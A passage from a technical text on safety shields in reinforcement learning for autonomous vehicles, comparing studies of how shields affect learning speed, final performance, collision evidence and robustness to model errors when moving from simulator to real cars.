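Blocking an action and recording the overruled choice both change the data the learner trains on, so a shield can affect how fast a car learns as well as how safely. The usual measure of learning speed is learning efficiency, the amount of driving experience the learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Where gains and losses come from

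Much of the gain comes from longer episodes. If a random pedal choice in heavy traffic has a one in ten chance of causing a crash, an unshielded car makes 8.8 decisions per episode on average instead of 20, and only 23% of its episodes reach the fifteenth decision. The car therefore gets little practice at situations that arise late in a drive, such as joining a queue.

The shield also stops the learner from repeating unsafe actions. If the checker rejects three of the eleven pedal settings, an unshielded learner that explores at random picks them 27% of the time. Masking them spreads those decisions over the other eight settings, so the learner tries each of the eight 37.5% more often.

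If the program records overruled actions as collisions, the learner also gets more negative examples, because, as Zoon points out, the shield overrules actions more often than an unshielded car crashes. These examples also penalise the right decision. If a car doing 20 m/s coasts when it is 35 m from a parked lorry, it can no longer avoid a crash, but it hits the lorry one decision later. An unshielded learner assigns the −1 to that later action and needs further updates to pass the penalty back to coasting, whereas a fabricated experience assigns the −1 to coasting immediately.

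On the other side, over-caution can put the best actions out of reach, and the learner gets no experience near danger.

The sharp edge of the safe range can also slow learning. At 10 m/s, Zoon's checker allows full throttle at a gap of 42 m and rejects it at 41 m. With fabricated experiences, the target for full throttle drops from a positive value to −1 within that metre. Neural networks tend to fit smooth curves and may need many examples to learn such a step. If the shield substitutes random safe actions and the program credits the results to the learner's choice, the results for that choice also vary, which makes its value harder to estimate.

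### Three driving comparisons

The highway study at Ford found the largest effect. Nageshrao and colleagues trained the same kind of network with and without their safety check on a simulated ring road with up to 30 cars. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of up to 200 decisions, one per second. With the check, the policy converged after nearly 2,000 episodes, at an average reward of −0.025 per decision, where the maximum is 0. Without it, the learner never found a decent policy and always ended up colliding. The published curves average 200 repetitions, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Learning was slow even with the check, since 2,000 full episodes contain 400,000 decisions, or about 111 hours of simulated driving.

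Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller effect that faded with training. Their car learned to choose its speed and lane on a 400 m stretch of two-lane road in CARLA, with two other vehicles. The checker predicted whether each other driver would change lanes, using a model based on regret theory, which assumes that people choose actions partly to avoid later regret. It then projected the positions of all vehicles 0.7 seconds ahead. If the learner's action would bring the car too close to another vehicle, the shield replaced a lane change with staying in lane, and acceleration with slowing down.

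Over 1,500 training episodes, the unshielded car crashed in 129 (8.6%) and the shielded car in none. The shielded car earned much more reward in the first 200 episodes. Both cars' rewards levelled off at about the same level near episode 800, although the unshielded car's kept fluctuating because it still crashed occasionally. In tests every 50 episodes, the shielded policy always scored higher.

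These results need some caution. Chen and colleagues show one pair of learning curves, and elsewhere in the paper they give a different collision rate for unshielded training, 14.5%, without explaining the difference. They fitted the driver model to one person's lane changes, and the simulated drivers followed the same model, so the checker had an exact model of their decisions. Every episode also began from the same positions.

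Zoon found that the shield had almost no effect on learning speed in traffic. The return roughly doubled during training for all learners, and the curves with and without a shield were hard to tell apart. The unshielded car drove somewhat faster throughout training, but runs varied enough that the ranges overlapped.

Zoon also tested an easier task, driving straight on an empty road without leaving it. The unshielded learner started with a much lower return because it kept leaving the road, but it caught up within the 200 training episodes. The table shows how the trained policies drove after Zoon removed the shields. No policy had a collision on the empty road.

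| Training | Speed on empty road | Speed in traffic | Collisions per km in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 22.6 ± 0.8 m/s | 5.5 ± 0.5 m/s | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| Shield with the braking-distance checker | 22.4 ± 1.1 m/s | 6.0 ± 0.4 m/s | 0.0 |
| Shield based on the proposer | 22.9 ± 0.9 m/s | 6.0 ± 0.1 m/s | 0.0 |
| Proposer alone, no learning | 10.2 ± 0.1 m/s | 5.2 ± 0.1 m/s | 0.0 |

The difference between 5.5 and 6.0 m/s is too small to show that shielding made the cars faster. With five runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the checker's speed gain is about −0.2 to 1.2 m/s. The comparison with the proposer is clearer. The learner did slightly better than the hand-written rule in traffic and drove more than twice as fast as the rule on the empty road.

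The unshielded car's higher speed during training may also come partly from how speed is averaged. If a car drives at 12 m/s for 6 seconds and then hits a queue, the episode ends with an average speed of 12 m/s. If the car instead brakes in time and follows the queue at 4 m/s for the remaining 24 seconds, its average is only 5.6 m/s.

Average speed also doesn't measure how smoothly the cars drove. Zoon ran the best policy of each kind once towards a vehicle parked 140 m ahead. From about 50 m away, the unshielded policy switched between throttle and brake at every decision, and it was still about 40 m from the parked vehicle when the episode ended. The policy trained with the checker approached more smoothly. In another drive, behind a vehicle moving at a steady 6 m/s, the unshielded policy was the smoothest. One drive per policy in each scenario is too few to show which kind of training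 produces a better ride.

### Why the results differ

The tasks differ most in how long the car has to avoid crashing. If every decision carried a 1% risk of a crash, 82% of Zoon's 20-decision episodes would run their full length, but only 13% of Ford's 200-decision episodes would. The Ford learner also kept exploring throughout training. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to 20% over the first 7,000 episodes and stayed there, so a full episode still included about 40 random choices, including lane changes.

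| | Ford highway | Chen and colleagues | Zoon, traffic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Speed and lane | Speed and lane | Pedal only |
| Other vehicles | Up to 30 | 2 | About 10 |
| Longest episode | 200 decisions | 400 m of road | 20 decisions |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Learner without a shield | Never learned the task | Caught up near episode 800 | Similar return throughout |

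Zoon's shields also rarely intervened, overruling less than about 3% of the learner's actions throughout training, or roughly one action every two episodes at most. A shield that intervenes this rarely cannot speed up or slow down learning much.

How much reward a car loses by crashing also varies. In Zoon's task, the reward is never negative until the car crashes, so crashing always loses reward. Ford's reward is never above zero. With Ford's discount factor of 0.9, a car that drives badly and loses 0.5 per decision has a discounted return of about −5. Unless the collision penalty is larger than that, the learner does better by crashing at once than by continuing to drive badly. This could help explain why the unshielded learner never recovered. With the check on, the car can rarely escape bad rewards by crashing, and it stays on the road long enough to discover better ones.

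In the study by Chen and colleagues, the learner loses 2,000 points for a collision and earns 10 per time step for driving at the target speed. At a collision rate of 8.6%, penalties would lower the unshielded learner's average by 172 points per episode, even if it drove as well as the shielded one between crashes. Part of the gap between the curves therefore reflects safety and is weak evidence about learning speed. Zoon explains the early gap on the empty road in the same way.

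All three studies also recorded overruled actions as collisions, so their shielded learners had these extra records to learn from as well as the shield's protection. None of the main comparisons separates the two effects. When Zoon left out the records in a separate test, the shielded learner drove more slowly throughout training and varied far more between runs. At least on that task, the records seem to account for a good part of the benefit.

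### When the best safe policy stays within reach

A shield might slow learning for a while without harming the final result. Alshiekh and colleagues had already shown that a suitable learning algorithm still finds the best policy the shield allows. That leaves open how much worse this policy is than the best safe policy.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that there is no loss if the shield is perfect. A perfect shield overrules an action only if the action could take the car out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The main argument is short:

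1. Any policy that drives through the shield is safe, so it can't earn more than the best safe policy.
2. The best safe policy never chooses an action that a perfect shield would overrule, so it passes through unchanged and the learner can find it.
3. The highest return with the shield on therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy.

A policy within ε of the best shielded return is therefore also within ε of the best safe return, provided the same shield stays on after training. The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules for how traffic moves don't change over time.

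Zoon's over-cautious checker is not perfect in this sense. On a road with several lanes, other drivers can always cause a crash, so a perfect shield can exist only if the designer assumes limits on what they do.

The theorem also compares only the final policies, not how quickly they are learned, so it would still hold if the shield made training take a hundred times longer. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of learning to future work.

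#### The price of an imperfect shield

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a limit on the loss from an imperfect shield. Their shield compares the risk of the learner's action with the risk of the fallback, and overrules the action if

risk(s, a) − risk(s, fallback) > η

Suppose the learner's action has a 6% risk of an accident, the fallback has a 5% risk, and η is 2%. The shield lets the action through because the two risks differ by less than η. A shield with a fixed limit of 3% would reject both, even though switching to the fallback would barely reduce the risk.

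During training, the learner receives a reward of −1 for an overruled action, and its record of the episode ends there. This is nearly the same device as Zoon's fabricated experience. After training, with the shield removed, the policy satisfies

best return − learned return ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Here P is the probability that the best policy would at some point choose an action the shield overrules, with early decisions counting more. The term ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the best one in the modified training problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), and the shield can reduce the return by at most 2P times that amount. With P = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the reduction is at most 0.4 out of 20, or 2%.

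If P is 0.5 or more, the limit exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. This happens on a motorway when an over-cautious checker rejects the best policy's following distance almost from the start. Before training, a designer could estimate P by running the checker on recordings of good human driving and counting how often it rejects the driver's actions.

A second limit covers safety without the shield. If the risk estimates are right and η is zero, the discounted probability of an accident is at most the fallback's own risk plus ε. This limit can be loose because ε is measured in units of return. A policy that falls 2% short of the highest possible return has ε = 0.4, which allows an accident probability of up to 40%. A high return alone is therefore poor evidence that the policy is safe without the shield.

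Wagener and colleagues tested shields on a simulated running robot called a half-cheetah, which had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One hand-written shield, which predicted the height after the next action, prevented every violation in training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe without it. They suspect that the shield rejected every available action in some states, leaving the learner no safe choice to learn. Policies trained with shields that planned several steps ahead stayed safe without them. A car would have the same problem in any state where the checker rejects all eleven pedal settings and the program records −1 for each.

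### A robot car and a drone

Experiments with robots show more directly when a shield speeds up learning. Oh and colleagues tested methods on two tasks with a simulated robot car, using five training runs for each method. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it must reach a fixed point without touching the wall or any of four pillars. As in model predictive shielding, the shield simulated taking each proposed action and then following a fallback policy.

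Neither task had any violations. On Circle, the shielded learner improved much faster than the unshielded one and ended with a higher return, but the shield made little difference on Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a fast robot on the circle is always close to hitting the wall, while the shortest path to the goal often avoids the obstacles. This fits the driving results, in which the shield helped most on tasks where an unshielded learner kept crashing.

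They also tried a shield that needed less computation because it used a neural network's estimate of safety instead of a simulation. The learner with this shield still committed some violations, though fewer than the unshielded learner, and its final return on Circle was no better. The quality of the shield therefore affected learning as well as safety.

Both shields needed their own training. Oh and colleagues first used reinforcement learning in the simulator to produce the fallback and the safety estimate, and the learning curves include only the steps after that. A designer can reuse the shield for other tasks with the same robot and hazards, which spreads the shield's training across those tasks. For a single task, learning with a shield may take at least as much total experience as learning without one.

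#### A drone with and without its filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The position limits were slightly narrower than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. The shield, which they call a safety filter, planned ahead and corrected unsafe actions by projection. They also started episodes only in states the filter could handle, and reduced the reward by a penalty that grew with the size of each correction.

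The drone trained with none of the three changes needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250, as the one trained with all of them. Drones trained with the filter and safe starts also reached 80% of their own final return ten times sooner. The choice of threshold thus changes the apparent gain by a factor of four. The gain also depends on the baseline. Against the fastest-learning unfiltered drone with a penalty for violations, the advantage at a return of 200 fell from 2.5 times to 1.8 times.

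These gains can't have come from longer episodes, because episodes continued after a violation whether the filter was on or off. Some of the gains came from the safe starting states, which improved learning considerably. If only the shielded learner starts from safe states, that improvement will be wrongly attributed to the shield.

With the filter, training took 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3, so the computation took about twice as long. In a more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14% to the time per step, because the simulation itself was slower. For a car that learns on a road, driving time is the main limit, so a shield that reduces driving is worth the extra computation if it can run fast enough.

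The trained drones also behaved very differently with the filter on and off:

| Training | Return with filter on | Return with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight of 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight of 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty weight of 100 | 202 | 202 |

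The drone that did best with the filter on was almost useless without it, and the training methods rank very differently in the two columns. Even the drones that kept their return without the filter sometimes broke the limits, so a return of 211 in both columns doesn't mean the filter was unnecessary.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew policies trained in simulation on a real drone, five times each with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375. The baseline trained without it scored 264, but 312 when its reward penalized violations, which removed most of the filter's advantage.

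### A fair test

A test on the single-lane task should separate the effect of blocking actions from the effect of recording them. It also has to show whether the learner adds anything to the shield. Six kinds of run would do this:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Learner without a shield, well tuned | The baseline |
| Learner with the shield, no records of overruled actions | The effect of blocking alone |
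| Learner with the shield and fabricated experiences | The combined effect |
| Learner without the shield, but with a fabricated experience whenever the checker objects | The effect of warnings alone |
| Random choice among the actions the shield allows | What the shield achieves without learning |
| Proposer alone | Whether learning improves on the hand-written rule |

The fourth run belongs in a simulator, because the checker evaluates the actions without blocking them and the car will crash. Researchers have used the last two runs. Bouton and colleagues' random driver avoided every collision but took three times as long as their trained one, which showed that safety came from the check and speed from learning. At Ford, Nageshrao and colleagues compared their trained policy with an extended version of the fallback rule. The trained policy was faster in light traffic, but its advantage shrank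 as traffic grew heavier and lane changes stopped being useful.

Every learner should make the same number of driving decisions. Zoon gave each learner 1,000 episodes, so an unshielded car that crashed often had less experience to learn from. Any decisions used to train the shield should count toward the shielded learner's total. All learners should also start from the same states, and each should be tuned separately. Zoon chose the network's settings by testing the unshielded learner, which may have given that learner a small advantage.

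At fixed intervals, the tester should pause training and run the current policy without random exploration, once with the shield on and once with it off. The tester should record collisions and speed separately, so that crash penalties aren't mistaken for slow learning. Learning efficiency is the number of decisions before the policy reaches a speed chosen in advance, such as 5.5 m/s, and stays above it. This speed should be the same for all learners, because a target based on a percentage of each learner's own final result would be lower for a worse learner.

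The overrule rate helps interpret the results. If it is close to zero from the start, the task is too easy to test the shield well. If it is still high at the end, the car depends on the shield. A falling rate can mean that the learner has understood the danger or that it has become timid, so the test should also count drives the car fails to finish, as Isele and colleagues did for turns at a junction.

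Five runs of each kind are too few to detect small effects. With the variation Zoon observed, a test would need about 14 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 m/s. One run took around ten hours, so comparing two kinds would take about twelve days on one machine.

### What zero collisions can prove

A test without collisions shows only that the collision rate is probably below some limit. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in D kilometres is

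e^(−λD)

Setting this chance to 5% and solving for λ gives the 95% upper limit, which is about 3/D.

At 6.0 m/s, Zoon's 500 test episodes for each kind of training cover at most 90 km, so the upper limit on the collision rate is 3/90 = 0.033 per kilometre, or one collision every 30 km. A car that crashed that often would have a 5% chance of completing the test without a collision. Each of the five policies drove at most 18 km, so the limit for a single policy is one collision every 6 km.

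The test was long enough to find a difference between the shielded and unshielded groups. At 0.2 collisions per kilometre, the unshielded policies had about 16 collisions in roughly 80 km. One badly trained policy can cause many collisions, so these 16 are not independent evidence. The standard deviation was as large as the average, which suggests that some policies crashed much more often than others. The strength of the comparison therefore depends mainly on the number of policies, which was five in each group, and training more policies would strengthen it more than testing the same ones for longer.

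Training provides more evidence about the shield itself. Five runs of 1,000 episodes cover up to 750 km, assuming an average speed of 5 m/s. If there are no collisions, the upper limit on the collision rate with the shield on is about one every 250 km. The shielded car in the study by Chen and colleagues covered about 600 km in training, which gives a limit of one every 200 km, but only for the one traffic situation that they repeated 1,500 times.

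Much lower rates are very hard to demonstrate by driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car has less than one collision per million kilometres, a tester needs three million kilometres without a collision. That would take about 16 years on one machine at 6 m/s in CARLA, which Zoon ran in real time. A single collision would raise the requirement to 4.7 million kilometres.

A proof can avoid this problem while the shield is on. The inductive argument for Zoon's braking-distance checker covers any distance driven, as long as its assumptions about the car and the road hold. It doesn't cover the trained policy without the shield, for which the main evidence is the 90 km of test driving.

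## When the models are wrong: from the simulator to a real vehicle

The safety proof for Zoon's checker assumes that the values for speed, gap and braking strength are correct. CARLA supplied all three exactly, but on a real road they come from sensors and brake tests, which can be wrong.

A training log can expose many of these errors if it stores the checker's prediction for each decision next to the speed and gap the car measures afterwards. Zoon made every prediction either exact or more dangerous than reality, so a gap longer than predicted is normal, because the vehicle ahead has usually kept moving. If the gap is shorter than predicted by more than the sensors' usual error, some part of the model is wrong.

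### Brakes weaker than the model assumes

Rain, worn tyres, a heavy load or a downhill slope can lengthen the stopping distance. From 15 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 14.1 m, but one that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 m. The extra 8.4 m uses up most of Zoon's 10 m buffer. This extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so it exceeds the buffer at about 16 m/s and reaches 23 m at 25 m/s.

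Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 24.1 m behind a parked vehicle, which is about the shortest gap the checker accepts at that speed. The car brakes fully for one step of 1.5 seconds. The model predicts that it will slow to 3 m/s with 10.6 m left. It actually slows to 7.5 m/s with 7.2 m left, and the checker rejects all eleven pedal settings. If the car keeps braking, it stops 1.6 m short of the parked vehicle, or hits it if the program measures gaps between the vehicles' centres.

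The log then contains two signs of the fault. The speed after hard braking is always higher than predicted, and the car enters a state with no approved action directly after full braking, which can't happen if the model is right. Both signs appear only when the car brakes hard. Gentle braking produces the same deceleration on a wet road as on a dry one, so thousands of ordinary decisions can match the predictions before the first emergency.

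The fix is to test the brakes before training, on the same road and with the same load, and give the checker the lowest result. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025) built shields for CARLA using a model that deliberately underestimated the brakes and overestimated the acceleration. For a second study on valet parking, Cano Córdoba sampled a detailed simulation of a real vehicle 100 times for each combination of pedal range and speed range. The shield's model then used the whole spread of measured speed changes instead of one average. An engineer could do the same with a real car on a test track.

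### Observations that come late or not at all

With a 0.3 s delay, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 6 m before it reacts. The delay may come from the sensors, the computer or the brakes.

A constant delay is hard to notice while the car holds a steady speed, because every measurement is late by the same amount and the predictions still fit. It becomes noticeable when the pedal changes. If the measured speed starts to fall 0.3 s after each brake command, the total delay is 0.3 s. The repair is simple on a single lane, where the checker adds the distance travelled during the delay (speed times delay) to the room the car needs.

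A missing observation can appear in the log as a sudden jump in the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the gap goes from 30 m to 80 m and then back to 29 m, the detector probably lost that vehicle for a moment and measured the distance to the next one. A program can guard against this by remembering the lost vehicle and treating it as parked where the sensors last detected it until they confirm that the space is empty.

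The opposite error, detecting something that isn't there, makes the car brake unnecessarily. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list both late braking in fog and overreaction to noisy detections among the common failures of learned driving. In their method, the learner explores less when its observations are unclear or when several value networks disagree, and there is no shield. In CARLA, the car had 0.006 collisions per kilometre with this rule and 0.008 without it. Without a figure for the variation between runs, such a small difference is weak evidence that the rule helps. The paper leaves transfer to real vehicles for future work.

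#### A shield that knows its information is old

At a junction, adding a few metres isn't enough, because the other vehicle's current position is uncertain. If the observation is 1.5 s old and that vehicle can speed up or brake at 2 m/s², it may be anywhere on a 4.5 m stretch. Cano Córdoba computed shields that account for this uncertainty.

The method treats driving as a game in which the car and the other road user take turns, as in the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues computed from a written rule. The program first solves the game with no delay. For a delay of one step, it allows an action only if that action would be safe from every state that the next observation might report. It then uses each result to compute the result for a delay one step longer. The shield must also store the car's actions since the last observation. Without that record, it must account for every action the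 car might have taken, and there may be no safe strategy at long delays.

The tests in CARLA covered a car meeting another car at a junction without signals, and a car approaching pedestrians at a crossing. Each step lasted 0.5 s, and the delay ranged from zero to three steps. The shields prevented collisions in every scenario. With longer delays, they intervened earlier and for longer. They also switched on and off repeatedly, because they kept acting on worst-case assumptions that didn't come true. Computing the junction shield took 1.5 s without delay and 167 s with a three-step delay.

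The driver in these tests was CARLA's own driving program, which Cano Córdoba had made more reckless. It didn't learn, so the results don't directly show how delay affects training. A grid-world test gives some idea of how much delay reduces performance. A robot had to collect treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. With a shield that limited its choice of actions, it collected 50.1 treasures in 2,000 steps without delay, 36.0 with a delay of one step and 30.2 with a delay of three. Interventions rose from 117 to 182. Most of the loss came with the first step of delay, so making a slow sensor slightly faster may help less than a designer hopes.

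### Road users who do what the model rules out

On Zoon's road, nobody reverses or cuts in, so the gap can never shrink by more than the distance the car has driven. If the log contains a larger drop, either one of those assumptions or a sensor has failed. A new vehicle in front of the car suggests that someone cut in. If the vehicle is the same one, it may have rolled backwards. For shields that predict regions instead of distances, the equivalent sign is a vehicle or pedestrian outside the predicted region.

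The designer can then add the behaviour to the model. Adding it as a worst case makes the car more hesitant everywhere, so the valet-parking study used probabilities instead. Cano Córdoba built a shield for a car that drives itself through a car park, following a planned path with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The shield controls only the throttle and brake. It compares each action with the safest one available and allows action a in state s if

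P(s, a) ≥ λ · P(s, safest action)

where P is the highest achievable probability of avoiding a collision over a fixed number of steps, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.95, if the safest action avoids a collision with a probability of 99%, any action with at least 94% passes.

This rule always leaves at least one action, but it doesn't limit the total risk. The thesis gives a counterexample in which an agent can take a risky action, survive and return to the same state. If λ is 0.9 and the action carries a 10% risk each time, the shield can allow it every time, and after ten repetitions the chance of a crash is 65%.

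The pedestrian model can also underestimate how far someone moves in a straight line. Each simulated pedestrian picks a new random speed and direction at every step, with larger speeds for children than for adults. After four steps, someone who keeps changing direction is typically only about two steps' distance from where they started, while a child running straight towards a ball is four steps away. The model's average speeds are well above walking pace, which partly makes up for this.

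The experiment ran in Prescan, a commercial driving simulator. It compared the shield with an ordinary automatic emergency brake, which reacts to the expected time to collision. The comparison used 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each simulated for 20 seconds.

| Average over the 20 scenes | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
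| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk (change in acceleration) | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Distance to the goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

The shield gave a smoother ride at about the same distance from pedestrians. The scenes varied so much that no single difference is strong evidence, although the measures of comfort all favour the shield. Cano Córdoba gives no collision counts, because the scenes were set up so that one of the systems had to act. With both systems together, the car used the brake pedal most and ended furthest from its goal, which is a concern for real cars because many already have an emergency brake.

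### A car that stays where it is

The repairs so far all make the checker more cautious, and their effects add up. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, Zoon's checker requires 25 m to stop plus the 10 m buffer. Weaker brakes raise the 25 m to 40 m, and the delay adds 6 m, so the car now needs 56 m instead of 35 m. In dense traffic, other drivers will fill a gap that long.

If the car hardly moves, the shield or the policy may be too conservative, and the overrule rate helps show which. If the shield repeatedly overrules the policy's choice of throttle, the shield is the cause. If the policy brakes and leaves the shield nothing to overrule, the policy itself is too conservative, perhaps because it learned from earlier false alarms. The log also records the distance to spare after each stop. If the smallest distance in a thousand stops is 25 m, the model is probably too strict for those conditions.

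The designer can then relax one assumption at a time, rechecking the measured gaps before relaxing the next. Koopman and colleagues' separate limits for different driving conditions also help. Cano Córdoba doubts that shields built for the worst case can be practical if they make the car too cautious, since passengers may lose trust in a car that hesitates without a visible reason.

Another option is to start with a crude safety rule and later replace it with a learned one. In *Two-Stage Safe Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Autonomous Racing*, Niu, Hu and colleagues first trained a racing car at low speed under a hand-written safeguard. It predicted the car's path with a simple steering model, which is accurate only at low accelerations. They used the data from this stage to train a second safeguard. Once the second safeguard could reliably detect and correct unsafe actions, it took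 over and the car learned to drive fast. In the racing simulator TORCS, the car reached an average of 127 km/h without leaving the track or hitting anything. This sequence would suit a real car, because the early data come from slow driving, where mistakes do less damage. The difficult part is deciding when the learned safeguard is good enough to take over, and a wrong decision would do more harm in a real car than in a simulator.

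### When no safe action is left

Any of these errors can make a proposer fail, and so can rounding. Cano Córdoba's junction model divided distances into steps of 2 m and speeds into steps of 1 m/s. The simulated car occasionally entered a state for which the shield had no safe strategy, although no collision followed. The valet-parking system could fail for another reason. It ran a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and allowed only the actions that every shield accepted. If one pedestrian required the car to brake and another required it to accelerate, no action would be allowed. This never happened in the tests, because braking fully was nearly always safe at parking speeds.

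An empty list of approved actions is a sign that a model is wrong. The mistake usually lies at least one decision earlier, because an approved action should always lead to a state with another approved action. An engineer should therefore compare the last prediction with the state the car reached. Too much speed after braking suggests a problem with the brakes, while a sudden drop in the gap between vehicles suggests that another vehicle behaved unexpectedly or a sensor was wrong.

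The car still needs an action in the meantime. On a single lane, this is usually full braking. Elsewhere, the shield can select the action with the lowest estimated risk. Neither is guaranteed to be safe, so on a real vehicle it makes sense to stop training after such an event until someone has explained it. The record of the event should also stay out of the learner's memory.

### Shields for models learned from data

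A program can learn a model from driving data, instead of a person correcting it by hand after each fault. This is dangerous if the shield treats a rough estimate as exact. If a driver ahead braked hard in 1 of 100 recorded cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the upper limit under a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence) is about 15%. If drivers braked hard in 100 of 10,000 cases, the upper limit is still 2.4%.

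#### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, June 2026) uses existing data to find a set of probabilities that contains the true one with high confidence. It builds the shield on the whole set by assuming that an opponent picks the most dangerous values in it.

Like ProSh, the shield starts with a budget, but this one limits the total probability of breaking the safety rule. Each action divides the budget among the states that might follow, and the shield allows the action only if the worst-case average of those shares stays within the current budget. Suppose the budget is 1% and an action leaves a risk of at least 2% if the vehicle ahead brakes and zero otherwise. If the data put the probability of braking between 10% and 60%, the worst case is 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, and the shield blocks the action. If more data narrow the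 range to between 20% and 40%, the worst case is 0.4 × 2% = 0.8%, and the shield allows it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe for the learned set of models. In their experiments, their shields kept to the safety limit, and the return improved with more data. Shields that relied on single estimates could violate the limit.

The shield has to be built from data collected beforehand, either on earlier drives or in a simulator. But a guarantee built on simulator data applies only to the simulator. For a car that has never driven on a road, the first useful data would have to come from human drivers or a hand-written controller.

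#### Adaptive shielding

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, August 2026) collects the data while the learner trains. The designer has to specify which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. The program counts how often each state follows and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

At each step, the shield allows every action that can keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. At first the ranges are so wide that no action qualifies, so the shield allows only actions whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best.

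They tested the method on five small simulated tasks, none of them driving. In most of them the adaptive shield led to about as few violations during training as a shield that knew the true probabilities. In one task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. These are the results for the final policies:

| Training in the gravity task | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
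|---|---|---|
| No shield | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| Adaptive shield | 3.9% | 8.27 |
| Shield with the true probabilities | 4.5% | 19.86 |

The adaptive shield was as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but the policy trained with it earned less than half as much reward. The first update to the shield also temporarily reduced the reward in three of the five tasks. The new shield allowed different actions, so the learner had to adapt as if the task had changed. The reward would dip in the same way when training a car after any major correction to the checker, and an engineer shouldn't mistake this for a fault in the learner.

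The number of steps the shield looked ahead strongly affected safety. In another task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a small risk at every step. Shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the agent choose the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. Shields that looked at least 100 steps ahead prevented this.

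The study's most awkward finding for driving is that a strict shield can keep the learner from exploring. The shield can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the learner has hardly tried, so it blocks both, and the learner never collects the data that would show the second is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield whenever it explores, which happens in 5% of decisions. When they restricted exploration to approved actions, the learner eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had accepted one route. This did no harm in some tasks, but in two others, including the gravity task, it kept the learner from finding better routes.

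On Zoon's road, the same rule would produce about one unshielded random action per episode, or 1,000 over the training. The shield there overruled up to about 3% of actions, so perhaps 30 of the 1,000 would be unsafe. That would break the condition of zero collisions per episode, or at least make meeting it a matter of chance. Such exploration belongs in a simulator or on an empty test track with soft obstacles.

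An optimistic shield is less strict than a robust one. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield allows it until more data show that it is too risky. In a simulated aircraft task, the robust shield was no safer than the optimistic one. It kept the learner on the first route that looked acceptable, because the risk ranges for less familiar routes were wider.

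Both methods also assume that the probabilities stay the same and that the list of possible next states is complete. Years of data from dry roads won't make the model's braking probabilities correct on the first icy morning, and a learned model can't assign any probability to a child running into the road if the designer left that event off the list.

### Training on a real vehicle

Several of the road tests described so far, including Isele and colleagues' turns at a T-junction and Nuro's drives on public roads, used policies that had learned in a simulator. Such tests can expose a difference between simulator and road, but the car makes its early, random mistakes in the simulator, where they do no damage. Training on the vehicle itself is much rarer.

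#### A small car with an automatic supervisor

The closest match to Zoon's idea is an experiment with a one-tenth-scale racing car. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained the learner from random starting values on a real track. The learner controlled only the steering, and the car drove at a constant 2 m/s.

Before training, a program computed a control invariant set for the track on a fine grid of positions and headings. The supervisor used this set as its checker. If the learner's steering would take the car out of the set, a simple controller steered it back towards the centre line. The learner received a penalty of −1, and its record of the episode ended there, although the car kept driving.

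Training on the car took two laps, or about 800 decisions. The car stopped after every 20 decisions to train the network, and the whole process took around ten minutes without a crash. By the end, the learner rarely chose an unsafe steering angle. Evans and colleagues then switched the supervisor off and compared the policy with one that had trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. On the real training track, the policy trained on the car finished a lap in 32.5 s, compared with 35.5 s for the simulator-trained policy, and steered far more smoothly. It was also faster on a second track.

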